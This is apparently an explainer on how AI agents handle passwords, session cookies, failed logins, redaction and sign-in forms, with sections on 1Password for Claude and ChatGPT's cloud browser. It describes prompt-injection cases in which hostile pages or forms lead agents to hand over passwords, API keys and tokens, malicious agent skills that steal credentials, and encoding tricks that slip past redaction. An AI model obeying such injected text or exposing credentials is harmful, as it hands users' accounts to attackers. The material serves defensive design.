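# How AI agents should handle passwords, sign-ins and failed logins on a user's accounts

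## What is at stake when an AI agent reaches a login page?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by repeatedly taking actions, such as clicking, typing and calling online services. Some agents write software or search the public web, while others work inside a person's accounts, where they download invoices, change bookings and sort email. Agents that work inside accounts eventually reach a login page. To continue, they need something that belongs to the account holder: a password, a code from a phone, or a browser that the website still recognizes.

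Logging in is routine for people, but it carries extra risks when an agent does it, and most of them come from how the agent works.

### The loop, the model and the harness

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Software sends the user's request to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request for an action. The software performs any requested action, adds the result to the earlier text and sends everything back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer.

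Agents that use websites follow the same cycle, using screenshots. OpenAI's *Computer use* describes a version for developers in which the model receives a screenshot and returns clicks, typing or scrolling, then the surrounding software executes them and sends a new screenshot. Engineers call this software the harness, and it also enforces limits.

The model acts on a website only through other software. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Computer use tool*, describes the developer's application as standing between Claude and the computer. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a hybrid of conventional software and AI models. Developers can therefore put a safeguard in the model's instructions, which the model may fail to follow, or in the application, which can block an action whatever the model returns.

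Two details of the loop matter at a login page. First, the context, meaning all the text and images the model receives at a step, keeps growing. Bolin explains that earlier messages and results go back to the model each time, so a password that enters at the third step is normally still there at the thirtieth. Second, Claude can return several actions at once, such as clicking a field, typing a password and pressing Enter. Anthropic tells developers who want human approval of consequential actions to check before each action in the batch, because a batch can complete a multistep action within a single turn. If a harness requests approval only between turns, the login may go through before the user is asked.

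### Kinds of credential

A credential is anything that proves the right to use an account. Credentials differ in what they let their holder do and in how long they last.

| Credential | What its holder can do | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Password | Begin a sign-in, and finish it if the site requires nothing else | Until someone changes it |
| One-time code | Complete a single sign-in, usually together with the password | Seconds or minutes |
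| Passkey | Sign in with a key stored on a device, after a fingerprint, face scan or PIN | Until the user removes it |
| Session cookie | Use the account as the signed-in user | Until sign-out or expiry, which varies widely by site |
| Access token | Make limited calls to a service | Usually a short time |
| Refresh token | Obtain new access tokens | Until it expires or the user revokes it |
| API key | Call a service from software, as the key's owner | Often until someone revokes it |

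Passwords are the most familiar long-lived credential. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the digital identity guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), forbids sites from requiring periodic password changes and requires a change only when there is evidence of compromise. There are good reasons for that policy, but it means a leaked password can keep working for years if nobody notices the leak. One-time codes are short-lived. Under the same guidelines, a site may accept a given code only once, a sign-in with a code sent to a phone fails if it isn't completed within 10 minutes, and an app that generates codes from the clock must move to a new one at least every two minutes. NIST writes these rules for US government services, and private companies may do otherwise.

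Passkeys mostly keep agents out. Copes (2026) explains in *How AI agents can log in without seeing your passwords* that the website sends a challenge, which the user's device signs only after the user touches a sensor or enters a PIN. An agent cannot do either, but it can pause for the user to do so.

The session cookie deserves more attention than it gets. After a successful sign-in, the website stores a value in the browser, which returns it with each later request. The site then checks this cookie instead of the password, so anyone who copies an ordinary cookie to another computer can skip both the password and the one-time code. NIST's *Session Management* likewise bases a continuing session on possession of a session secret such as this cookie. Google's *Fighting cookie theft using device bound sessions* explains that cookie theft defeats two-factor authentication because it happens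 after login. Cookies do expire, and many sites require signed-in users to prove their identity again (re-authentication) before they change a password or a bank account number. But a cookie is usually enough to read a customer's documents or send messages in the customer's name.

How long a session cookie keeps working depends on the site. For the middle of its three assurance levels, NIST recommends that a session end after at most 24 hours, or after one hour without activity. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) reports that cookies often have long lifetimes, and that criminals steal them with malware and sell the access. Device Bound Session Credentials tie a session to a key inside the computer's security chip. The site issues only short-lived cookies, and the browser must prove that it holds the key before it gets new ones.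 Chrome on Windows gained the feature in April 2026, and by the end of May it was on by default for customers of Google's office suite, Workspace, according to *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (Google, 2026). Websites must also add support for it. The feature stops a thief on another machine, but it does not restrain an agent that works in the user's own browser, because that browser holds the key.

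NIST warns that an access token and its refresh token may remain valid long after the session has ended and the user has left, and it tells sites not to treat a token alone as a sign that the user is present.

### How an agent comes to be signed in

The simplest method is to give the agent the password. Anthropic tells developers whose agent must log in to put the username and password in the prompt, between tags that mark them as credentials. It also warns that working inside logged-in applications raises the risk from prompt injection, which is text written into a page, message or file to make the model follow the writer's instructions instead of the user's. Copes ranks putting the password in the prompt as the worst available method and would accept it only for a throwaway test account. A password manager can fill in the form without showing the model the password, which removes much of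 the objection.

An agent can also work in a browser that is already signed in, as ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet and Claude in Chrome do, according to Copes. Nobody types a password, so none enters the context, but the agent can use every account open in that browser, including those unrelated to the task. Copes advises giving the agent a separate browser profile with only the accounts it needs.

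The narrowest form of access is a limited token. Under OAuth, the usual standard, the user signs in on the service's own page and agrees to a stated range of access, and the agent's software receives a token that works only within that range. The user can later revoke the token without changing their password. The token still needs protection. In one arrangement Anthropic describes for its own agents, a vault holds the OAuth tokens and a proxy uses them on the agent's behalf, so code written by the model cannot reach them. But Copes points out that banks and airlines do not offer this kind of access to a customer's personal account, so the login form is the only way in.

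### An electricity bill and an expired session

Suppose a customer asks an agent to fetch the latest electricity bill from the supplier's website. The agent works in the customer's own browser. The customer last signed in two weeks ago and the session has since expired, so the browser shows a login form instead of the list of bills. The site requires an email address, a password and then a six-digit code sent to the customer's phone. The supplier offers no way to grant access with a token. Anyone who signs in can reach the customer's bank details and a form for ending the contract, as well as the bills.

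At this point, it is unclear whether the agent has permission to sign in. The customer asked for a bill without mentioning signing in, may have assumed the old session would still work, and has no way of knowing that the agent is about to use a password. One could still argue that the request covers whatever the task needs, as it might for a human assistant with a standing arrangement. In its developer guidance on computer use, OpenAI says users should stay in control of data transmission, and it counts typing sensitive information into a form as transmission. By that standard, the agent needs confirmation, meaning the customer's explicit approval of this one action, before it enters the password.

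A fake login form can look identical to a real one in a screenshot, and either could plausibly appear when a session expires. *Phishing the agent* (Daly and a co-author, 2026), a post on the website of the identity company Okta, describes a case in which a form on a mock website asked for an email address. The agent handed over the email address, a password, an API key and an access token for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The case shows how much one mistake can expose when an agent holds many credentials, but not how often mainstream products fail in this way, because the agent ran on an "uncensored" model.

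If the model types the password, the password enters its context and probably the trace, the stored record of the agent's run. NIST encourages sites to offer a button that displays the password in place of dots, which helps people who mistype but also lets a screenshot capture the password.

The supplier's site may reject the login because the customer has changed the password, the model mistyped a character, or the site has a temporary fault. The error message often doesn't show which. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) recorded that Operator, an early browser agent, made errors when it copied random-looking strings such as API keys from the screen. Newer models are far more capable, but they may still miscopy a strong password, which is also a random-looking string.

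An agent runs in a loop that continues by default, so it may retry a failed login. A sample prompt from Anthropic has the model check each step with a screenshot and "try again" if the step failed. Retrying is sensible when a dropdown menu doesn't open, but at a login form each attempt may count toward a lockout, in which the site refuses further sign-ins after too many failures. The step limits in the companies' sample code do little to prevent this, because Anthropic's example stops after 10 rounds and OpenAI's after 20, which leaves room for several wrong passwords.

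The code on the customer's phone may expire while they are in a meeting. An agent that can also read the customer's messages might fetch the code itself, and then the extra check no longer involves the customer.

A successful login opens the whole account, including the contract form. 1Password, whose password manager can sign Claude in to websites, says its guarantees do not cover the agent's behavior once a session exists. Ordinary mistakes matter here as much as attacks. When OpenAI ran Operator's model without safeguards on 100 everyday tasks, it counted 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Five of them were irreversible to some degree or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong recipient. The test dates from January 2025, so its error rate is weak evidence of how often current agents fail, but an agent could easily make the same kind of mistake on a website with a button for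 ending the contract.

After the agent saves the bill and finishes the task, it still has access to the customer's account. The new cookie is still in the browser, and the password may still be in the trace. Ending the conversation does not necessarily sign the agent out because, as OpenAI notes, the conversation and the environment in which the agent acts have separate state. The agent could open the account again an hour or a month later for another purpose.

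### Four rules

Four rules answer these problems:

- Ask before use: the agent gets the user's confirmation before it uses a credential.
- Do not log or repeat: passwords, codes and other secrets stay out of the model's context, its replies and the trace.
- Do not reuse beyond the task: access that the user granted for one task ends with that task.
- Do not retry automatically: after a failed login the agent stops and reports, and makes another attempt only with new information or on the user's decision.

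The rules on asking the user, exposure, reuse and retries come from different sources, and no single document appears to state all four. Companies that sell agents have written most of the rules about asking. The limits on exposure and reuse draw on security standards and the design of password managers, and the rule on retries comes mostly from how engineers handle failed requests.

Three of the four rules in the security description of 1Password for Claude are that the agent never handles secrets, that a human approves every release of a credential, and that access is short-lived and confined to one session. The fourth concerns encryption. If a login fails, 1Password clears the filled values from the page before it reports the failure to the agent, but it does not address whether the agent may then try again. OpenAI's guidance calls for confirmations and limits on the length of a run, but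 it has no specific rule for repeated logins. Anthropic's instruction to put the password in the prompt conflicts directly with keeping it out of the context. NIST requires websites to cap consecutive failed attempts at 100 or fewer, but it places no such duty on the software trying to log in.

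## Where does a password go once an agent has seen it?

The customer whose session with the electricity supplier has expired may type the password, say "Heron&42", into the chat because that is quickest. Several pieces of software will copy it before the bill arrives, and some of those copies will remain after the task ends. This is a good reason to follow Anthropic's advice that people who use Claude be careful about sharing passwords, health records and bank details in a conversation.

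### Copies during the task

A password sent in chat stays in the model's context for the rest of the task. To fill in the login form, the model must write the password again in a tool call, which is a request to perform an action. The details of the request, such as the field to use and the text to type, are called its arguments. In one of OpenAI's sample programs, the model types the name "Mira" into a visitor badge form, and the name appears in the arguments as plain text. A password would appear in the same place. The sample also passes the text to a function that approves or refuses each action. If a developer has the program record what it approved, that record will contain another copy of the password.

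After the action, the harness returns a screenshot or the text of the page. Most sites show a typed password as dots, but other secrets appear in readable form, such as a one-time code in an open email or a newly created API key. In a tutorial from OpenAI, the model opens a fictional parcel notice and reports the locker number and pickup code. By the end of the run, the pickup code has appeared on the page, in a screenshot sent to OpenAI, in the model's answer and in the text the program prints for the developer. A one-time code for a bank account would end up in the same places. OpenAI tells developers to keep credentials out of page text and screenshots.

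Secrets can also end up in web addresses. Some scripts add a key or password to the end of an address, and the sign-in links that many sites email to users contain a credential. Browsers keep addresses in their history, and websites commonly record them. An agent may also quote an address in its report to show where it found a bill.

The trace can include the chat message, the tool call, the screenshot, the address and the answer. Developers read traces to find out why a run failed, so they are likely to open the trace of a failed login and share it with colleagues.

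### Copies that remain afterwards

The company that runs the model may keep its own record. OpenAI's samples switch off a storage setting, but the company warns that this does not stop all data retention. It also warns that a company hosting the agent's browser has its own data policy. According to *30 jours ou 5 ans*, from the French technology site Clubic, Claude's consumer service keeps the full chat history by default, and deleted conversations stay on Anthropic's servers for another 30 days.

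Many agents also have a long-term memory, separate from the chat history. Kim and colleagues describe memory as a store of knowledge and past actions that an agent can search when making later decisions, and warn that memory lasting across sessions can leak private data. According to Clubic, Claude writes some memory entries automatically, based on what it judges useful. A note with the supplier's login steps would be useful next month, but if it included "Heron&42", the password could enter the context of an unrelated conversation.

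It can be hard to tell where something in an agent's memory came from. Claude Duet is an assistant that works in the background across a user's connected apps, and Anthropic opened it to a first group of subscribers in October 2026 (*Introducing Claude Duet*, 2026). Users can hold separate conversations on different topics, but these all share one memory, according to ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026). Disconnecting an app does not erase what the memory already holds from it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue*. To erase that, the user also has to reset the memory.

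Kim and colleagues describe systems in which one model plans the steps and another carries them out, and larger ones in which several specialized agents cooperate. If the planner has the password in its context and asks another agent to fetch the bill, the simplest instruction includes the password. The password is then also in the second agent's context and trace, perhaps with a different provider. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) mentions an attack on roughly 50 organizations in which an agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. The attackers presumably wanted the credentials kept, but delegation and memory could also preserve a customer's password without anyone intending it.

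### A study of leaks in agent skills

The most detailed evidence on how credentials leak from agents concerns skills, add-on packages that combine written instructions for the model with scripts it can run. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took a snapshot of 170,226 skills on the open marketplace SkillsMP on February 12, 2026, and drew a stratified random sample of 17,022.

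They first searched each skill for words and formats associated with credentials, which ruled out 8,343 skills. In the rest, they checked whether the written instructions paired a credential with an action such as sending or logging it. They also checked whether the code passed a credential to a function that prints text, writes a file or contacts a server. This left 3,156 candidates.

The researchers ran each candidate skill in an isolated environment with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They supplied fake credentials with unique markers so they could match a leak to the skill that caused it. They ran each skill three times on its advertised task and three times on material containing hostile text, such as a web page with instructions to output the API key. Skills that showed signs of a leak in at least two ordinary runs or any hostile run went on to manual review.

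Three of the researchers independently reviewed the remaining 1,427 skills, comparing what each did with what its documentation declared. They judged 907 benign, 437 vulnerable through the developer's negligence and 83 malicious. The 520 affected skills make up 3.1% of the full sample and contain 1,708 issues, which the researchers sorted into ten patterns.

| Pattern | Cause | Typical form | Issues |
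|---|---|---|---|
| Information exposure | Negligence | Secrets in debug output, console logs or service responses | 1,007 |
| Hardcoded credentials | Negligence | Secrets in code, documentation or settings files | 249 |
| Insecure storage | Negligence | Secrets in command-line arguments or web addresses | 110 |
| Artifact leakage | Negligence | Secrets in command history, temporary files or caches | 5 |
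| Remote exploitation | Malice | Back doors that let an attacker run commands | 176 |
| Defense evasion | Malice | Encoding that hides what the code does | 116 |
| Credential compromise | Malice | Theft of keys, or deception that obtains them | 28 |
| Data exfiltration | Malice | Keyloggers and scripts that send data to an attacker | 12 |
| Resource hijacking | Malice | Cryptocurrency mining | 4 |
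| Persistence | Malice | Lasting access for the attacker | 1 |

Debug logging accounted for 59% of all 1,708 issues and affected 352 skills, making it by far the most common pattern. Developers had added print statements to inspect values while writing the code, then published the skills without removing them. The abstract gives debug logging's share of vulnerabilities as 73.5%, but that percentage covers only the 1,371 issues that came from negligence.

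In 397 of the 520 skills (76.3%), a reviewer had to read the written instructions and the code together to find the problem. In another 107 the problem was visible in the code alone, and in 16 it was visible in the instructions alone. One malicious skill promised to fetch weather forecasts, but its code read the user's credential file and sent the contents to an attacker. The description looks harmless by itself, and many legitimate skills also read a credential and contact a server, so a reviewer would detect the theft only by asking why a weather forecast needs that file.

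Printing a password is riskier in an agent than in an ordinary program. An ordinary program's output normally goes to a screen or a log file, and an outsider needs access to one of them to read it. An agent's harness adds the output to the model's context. The model can then repeat the password in a reply or use it in another tool call, and anyone who can get text into that context can try to extract it. Chen and colleagues found a skill for Google Workspace that printed an access token and a refresh token. In their test, hostile text in material the agent processed was enough to expose the tokens.

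A well-designed script can use a token to contact a service and return only the result, so the model never needs to see the token. But a leftover debugging statement that prints the token puts it into the model's context anyway.

These numbers are harder to apply to people who use agents. The 3.1% does not measure the share of users or tasks affected, because the researchers sampled skills from a marketplace and counted a skill nobody installs as much as a popular one. They used fake credentials, one agent and one marketplace. They could also have missed leaks, because each test run stopped after two minutes and the code analysis lost track of a secret once the program copied it into another variable.

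The paper's claim that 466 of the 520 skills leaked during normal execution should also be read with care. Its own classification places 237 of them in a group that leaked under hostile text and in at most one of the three ordinary runs. Only the other 283 skills leaked repeatedly with no attack.

The study also provides little information about website passwords. API keys and tokens made up more than half of the hardcoded credentials, and many of those belonged to the developer who published the skill. Printed output would expose a customer's password in the same way, but the study doesn't measure how often that happens.

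After Chen and colleagues reported their findings, the marketplace removed all 83 malicious skills and developers fixed 91.6% of the hardcoded cases. But the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies of the code. The electricity customer has a similar problem, because deleting the chat doesn't delete any copy in a trace or a memory. Changing the password makes every copy useless for signing in, although it may not end sessions that are already open.

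### Repeating a password to the user

An agent should not repeat a credential in a reply, even to the person who supplied it. The user gains almost nothing from seeing it again, and the reply adds a copy to the chat history that may also appear in a phone notification or on a shared screen.

The agent also has only weak evidence of who is asking. The request could come from someone who has picked up an unlocked phone, or from hostile text in a page the agent has read. If the agent may reveal the password whenever its user asks, the model must reliably tell the user's words from everyone else's, and prompt injection exploits the difficulty of doing that. A complete ban on revealing passwords is simpler to follow and to check. The agent can still report that it entered the password for the home electricity account and that the site rejected it. A user who suspects a typing mistake can enter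 the password again.

According to Help Net Security, Claude Duet's instructions forbid it to share credentials, full card and bank account numbers, or government identification numbers, even when asked. It may share health and financial details with the user's explicit consent, and an instruction to send the information can count as consent.

Anthropic also added a second check, a separate classifier that examines outgoing messages for sensitive information. A classifier is software trained to sort text into categories. The checks also cover files that Duet uploads through its browser. If they block a message, Duet can remove the sensitive part and submit a new version for the user's approval. Keeping the classifier separate is useful because a web page that misleads the model doing the work may not mislead the classifier.

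Anthropic acknowledges that these checks may miss sensitive information or flag harmless messages during the preview. A missed password can reach a stranger. False alarms delay emails and may teach the user to ignore warnings. Help Net Security doesn't report how often either error occurs. It says that internal teams tried to make Duet leak information and that an outside firm examined the service with access to its source code, but not what they found.

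The check also has to cover every way the agent can send text out. Help Net Security mentions messages and uploads, but not text that the agent types into an ordinary web form or puts in a web address. Checking outgoing text also doesn't affect copies already in the context, the trace or the memory. Duet reduces that problem by keeping passwords and sign-in tokens away from the model, although a password in an email the agent reads could still reach the context.

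### How redaction works and where it fails

Redaction means replacing a secret with a placeholder, such as "[password removed]", before the text is passed on. The most precise method is to search for the exact value. This works when the software already has the secret, for instance from a credential broker. It does not help much when the user types the password into the chat, because the harness cannot identify with certainty which word is the password.

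Another method is to search for patterns. Many API keys begin with a fixed prefix, and Chen and colleagues used such prefixes in their keyword search. They recommend that agent software remove recognizable credentials from printed output before it enters the conversation. But a password that someone made up, such as "Heron&42", has no standard form that would identify it as a secret.

Even an exact search fails if the password is written in a different form. In a web address, "&" normally becomes "%26", so the password appears as "Heron%2642". In Base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits, it becomes "SGVyb24mNDI=". Anyone can easily reverse either change, but a search for the original finds nothing. Chen and colleagues found a developer's secret encoded in Base64 in the published code of a skill. Redaction software can search for the common encodings too, but a hostile page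 can contain instructions telling the model to use a less common one, such as spelling the password backwards.

A program may also split the password. If an agent presses one key at a time, the trace may record an eight-character password as eight separate actions. Software that checks a reply in small pieces as the model produces it can miss a password that spans two pieces. Similarly, a message that the password "starts with Heron" doesn't contain the whole password, but it leaves an attacker only three characters to guess.

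A text search for "Heron&42" will not find the password in a screenshot, even if the model can read it there. OpenAI's sample program, for instance, sends each screenshot to the model as a Base64 string, which encodes the image as a whole rather than the text in it. Developers can cover the password field before the harness takes the screenshot, or use software that recognizes text in images. Covering the field is more reliable, provided the software doing it knows where every secret will appear. OpenAI's instruction to keep credentials out of screenshots avoids the problem if developers can follow it.

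Redaction can also remove too much. A six-digit code may match part of an invoice number, and a password that is an ordinary word may appear all over a page. If the agent needs the invoice number, redacting part of it makes the task fail.

Where redaction happens matters as much as how well it works. A filter that cleans the trace keeps people's data out of the developer's logs, but the model has already received the password and can repeat it. To keep the password out of the model's context, the filter must act before the text reaches the model. Chen and colleagues list redacting printed output before it enters the context as an open problem.

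### An audit log without secrets

Despite these risks, an agent can keep a log of its sign-ins, because the log doesn't need to include the password. The customer may later need to know whether the agent signed in, when it did so and who approved it. A company investigating a hijacked account needs the same facts.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes widely used security guidance, recommends logging sign-ins but keeping credentials out of the logs. The 2024 version of its *Logging Cheat Sheet* tells developers to log successful and failed sign-ins where possible, along with failures in access control and session management. *Log Content*, from version 4.0.3 of OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard, forbids applications to log credentials or payment details. This ban applies at all three of the standard's security levels, but the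 standard requires a record of sign-ins only at the upper two. Version 4.0.3 is an older edition, and the current wording may differ. OWASP still treats secrets in logs as a security failure. The 2025 edition of the OWASP Top 10, a list of major risks to web applications, includes this weakness under logging and alerting failures, according to the reference page *CWE-532*.

A log entry for the electricity customer could look like this:

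| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Time | November 12, 2026, 09:14:32 UTC |
| Task | Run 5831: download the latest electricity bill |
| Site | Supplier's login page, host name only |
| Account label | Home electricity |
| Type of credential | Saved password |
| Approval | Account holder approved this one sign-in at 09:14:05 |
| Outcome | Rejected: wrong email address or password |

The entry records a failed sign-in, as OWASP advises, and contains no credential. MITRE's *MID-084*, from a US nonprofit research organization, gives a similar example in which a device logs a user's attempt to sign in and the network address it came from, but not the password. The approval field goes beyond these examples because an agent's log needs evidence that the user wanted to sign in. An ordinary website can usually assume this about the person who typed the password.

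Some of the details prevent accidental leaks. The entry gives only the site's host name because a full web address may contain a token. It uses a label the customer chose in advance rather than the text the agent typed into the username field, because an agent can type the password into that field by mistake. The software chooses the outcome from a fixed list instead of copying the site's response.

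The program should build the entry from these fields alone. Saving the whole tool call and removing the secrets later brings back all the weaknesses of redaction, though a developer may find it easier. The UK Home Office's *securing application logging* warns developers about secrets logged by accident as part of a larger object. A tool call is such an object because its arguments include whatever the agent typed. A credential broker makes the safe entry easier to build, because 1Password, for example, gives Claude only a description of the saved item and a report of whether the attempt succeeded.

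Investigators sometimes need to tell whether two log entries belong to the same session. *Log Content* allows session tokens in a log if the application first hashes them, which turns each one into a fixed string that nobody can practically reverse. The same token always gives the same string, so investigators can still match the entries. Hashing protects a session token because the token is long and random, but an attacker can recover a six-digit code by hashing all million possible values and comparing the results. Many passwords are also easy to guess, so neither passwords nor codes belong in an audit log in any form.

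A log of this kind would not show that an agent had put the password into an email, or that several harmless-looking requests formed an attack. Anthropic gives a similar reason for keeping the content of conversations. It used to offer business customers the option of having prompts and responses discarded after analysis, but starting with its Fable 5 model it began keeping them for 30 days. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that effective detection requires comparing data across time and accounts. Stolen credentials are one of the clearest cases, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026), because requests made with a stolen key look ordinary individually. The article also notes that Anthropic does not claim that detection needs exactly 30 days.

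However, keeping conversations for security purposes also keeps any passwords in them. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic has since opened as a public beta, keeps the full conversations in cloud storage that the customer controls and encrypts, and automated systems scan them there. When the systems detect a possible threat, they create a report for the customer's security team that contains neither prompts nor responses, according to Help Net Security. The team can share the report without sharing the conversation. This limits who can read any passwords in the stored conversations but does not remove them. The product is for organizations, so when an individual types a password into a consumer chat, it stays on the provider's servers under the provider's retention rules.

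## How can an agent sign in without seeing the password?

An agent can sign in without seeing the password if someone or something other than the language model enters it. The model then cannot repeat the password, because it never received it. The user can take control of the browser or type the password into a form that bypasses the chat, or a password manager can fill in the login page. If the service issues limited tokens, a proxy can hold one and add it to the agent's requests, so the agent doesn't need a password.

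### Takeover

In a takeover, the agent pauses at the login page and the user takes control of the browser. The electricity customer would see a message that the supplier's site requires a login, open the agent's browser, check the address, and type the password and the six-digit code. After the customer hands back control, the agent's next screenshot would show the list of bills.

Takeover protects the password only if the harness stops taking screenshots and recording keystrokes while the customer types. ChatGPT Work, an OpenAI agent with its own browser on a remote computer, lets the customer take over by opening a link on a phone or computer. In *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that the model cannot see a username or password that the customer enters in a separate sign-in form, but it makes no such promise there about takeover.

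Takeover can get past steps that stop software, because a person does the signing in. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, the reviewer took over on Apple's affiliate-link dashboard to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to tell people from programs. After several challenges, the agent was able to collect the data he wanted. On other sites, the takeover screen froze or the login panel never appeared. The review came out the day after OpenAI introduced sign-in, so the company may have fixed these faults since.

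Whether a passkey works can depend on where the browser runs. If it runs on the user's computer, the user can touch the fingerprint sensor when the site requires it. A browser in a data center has no direct connection to that sensor, so a passkey may fail there even when the user takes over the browser. The ChatGPT desktop app has a browser that runs on the user's computer. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, ChatGPT can wait while the user signs in, and the browser supports autofill, password managers and extensions. The user and the model can see the same page, which helps the user check the agent's work but makes it more important that the model not view the page during a login.

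The main drawback of takeover is that the customer has to be available. If the agent reaches the login page while the customer is in a meeting, it has to wait until the meeting ends.

### A sign-in form outside the chat

In July 2026, ChatGPT Work could not sign in to websites. The July version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* said that the cloud browser worked only on public pages, accepted no credentials and did not use password managers. If a site required a login, the task stopped. OpenAI added sign-in on August 25, and Notebookcheck pointed out that the company's documentation had said shortly before that the browser could not sign in. OpenAI's sample tasks now include signing in to a utility account to compare plans.

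When ChatGPT reaches a supported login page, it pauses while a second model checks the sign-in request and its destination for signs of phishing. The user then sees the site's address, a preview of its login form and a secure form for the username and password, and can inspect the live site before typing anything. ChatGPT sends the entries directly to the remote browser. If the site also requires a code, the user enters that too, and ChatGPT then resumes work in the signed-in session.

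The form and the chat box may appear on the same phone screen, but only text from the chat enters the model's context. OpenAI therefore tells users never to paste passwords, security codes or payment details into the conversation. If a customer offers a password in chat, an agent built this way should also decline it and open the form.

OpenAI promises that the model cannot see the username and password and that ChatGPT does not store them. The password still passes through OpenAI's app and the remote computer, so the customer has to trust the company's ordinary software with it. Notebookcheck reports that password managers work with the form. But a password manager normally chooses a login by the page's address, and this page belongs to ChatGPT, so the customer may have to pick the supplier's login by hand.

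When MacStories tried the form, it did not work at all in Safari on a Mac, and some websites blocked the login. But on an iPhone, the reviewer signed in to a site with a simple username-and-password login, and the agent answered his questions about the site. OpenAI acknowledges that websites may block automated browsers even when the same page works in the customer's own browser.

Claude Duet, Anthropic's background assistant, also uses a form. According to Help Net Security, the customer types the password into the form in the Claude app, which encrypts it and sends it to Duet's cloud browser to enter on the website. Encryption protects the password in transit, but the cloud browser has to decrypt it before typing it in.

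The browser runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that Anthropic dedicates to it. The model controls the browser only through commands to open pages, click and type. It has no command for reading cookies, so it can use a signed-in session but can't copy the session's cookie. The model does receive the text of web pages, so if the supplier's site displayed a recovery code after login, the form would not hide it from the model.

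There is less evidence about Duet's form than about the other products. ETV Bharat reported at launch that Anthropic would soon share more about safety in Duet. Help Net Security's account relies on Anthropic's own description and dates from when Anthropic was still testing the cloud browser and the form. Anyone can imitate a password form, so Anthropic tells customers that genuine requests appear only in the Claude app or on claude.ai, during a sign-in they started.

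### Filling by a password manager

A customer who uses a password manager has already stored the supplier's password. In October 2025, 1Password introduced a way for agents to use stored logins, on the principle that raw credentials should never enter the model's context (*Closing the credential risk gap for browser use AI agents*, 1Password). The company applied the idea to Anthropic's agent in July 2026 (*1Password for Claude Lets AI Log In Without Seeing Your Passwords*, MacRumors, 2026).

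1Password for Claude works in the customer's own browser on a Mac. It needs a desktop app and a browser extension from each company. A login goes through these steps:

1. The customer pairs the two desktop apps once. 1Password uses the Mac's code-signing system to check that the Claude app comes from Anthropic and is on 1Password's list of partners. It then names the app and the 1Password account in a prompt, and the customer confirms the pairing.
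2. When Claude starts a new session, 1Password creates cryptographic keys for that session alone. Every later request must prove possession of those keys.
3. At the login page, Claude sends a request that describes what it wants to do, such as signing in to the supplier's website, and it can add a short reason.
4. 1Password's desktop app displays the request with a matching login preselected. The customer can approve it, choose another login, add more or refuse. Approval requires a fingerprint or another biometric check.
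5. The desktop app sends the approved login to the 1Password extension over an encrypted channel. The extension fills it in only if the page matches a website saved with that login.
6. Claude stops reading the page. 1Password fills in the fields, submits the form and verifies that the submission happened.
7. If the submission fails, 1Password clears every field it filled. Only then does Claude regain its view of the page.

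1Password treats each part of Claude's request as an untrusted claim. It uses the request only to search for matching logins and displays it as plain text, so the wording cannot trigger the release of a login or imitate one of 1Password's own buttons. This is sensible because a hostile page may have misled the model before it sent the request. 1Password can verify which app and session the request came from, but not whether the stated reason is true, so the customer has to judge that from the prompt.

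A single approval can cover several logins. ITPro's *1Password teams up with Anthropic to give Claude access to your credentials* reports that Claude can work across multiple sites in one task without a prompt at each step. This fits 1Password's description if the customer approves all the logins at the start, since each approved item stays available until the session ends.

The extension also has to prevent Claude from bypassing the approval prompt. Normally, 1Password displays suggestions beside a login field, and one click fills in the password. An agent that controls the mouse could click a suggestion itself. While an agent controls a browser tab, a feature called Agentic Mode removes these suggestions and the rest of 1Password's interface from the page. It turns on even for customers who have not connected 1Password to Claude.

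According to 1Password's security description, Agentic Mode restricts only the tab that the agent controls. But according to its setup instructions, customers cannot use the extension to sign in to other websites until they close Claude's group of tabs. A customer who wants to check a bank account while Claude fetches the electricity bill may therefore have to interrupt the agent.

1Password explains that, by default, it matches saved logins by domain rather than full address, so a login saved for auth.example.com can also be suggested on example.com or support.example.com. This helps when a supplier moves its login page to another part of its website, but it also means the customer has to trust every part of the website under that domain. When an agent fills in a login, the extension's ordinary rules apply, and 1Password further limits filling logins into iframes, which are pages embedded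 within other pages.

The pause during filling is needed because the password is briefly in the login form, where a screenshot could capture it. 1Password's description doesn't make clear what happens if a site rejects a submitted password without reloading the page, in which case the password can stay in the field. Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* says that 1Password checks after each fill that no credentials remain exposed on the page. If the check works as described, it should catch a leftover password.

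Claude receives a description of the saved login that contains only its title, username or email address, and websites. The username helps Claude choose between two accounts on the same site. The password stays on the customer's Mac until the form goes to the website, and neither company's servers handle it on the way. 1Password accepts some remaining risks. Someone who already controls the Mac could interfere with the process, and any script running on the login page can read what 1Password enters, as it could if the customer typed it.

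The first release filled in usernames, passwords and one-time codes, but it did not support passkeys or stored credit cards. 1Password also warned that buttons such as "Sign in with Google" might not work. Setup can go wrong too. In *Give Claude access without giving up your credentials*, a thread on 1Password's community site, one business user reported that the approval prompt never appeared, even though both companies' settings were on. This kind of fault blocks the login without exposing the password, but it may tempt the user to paste the password into the chat.

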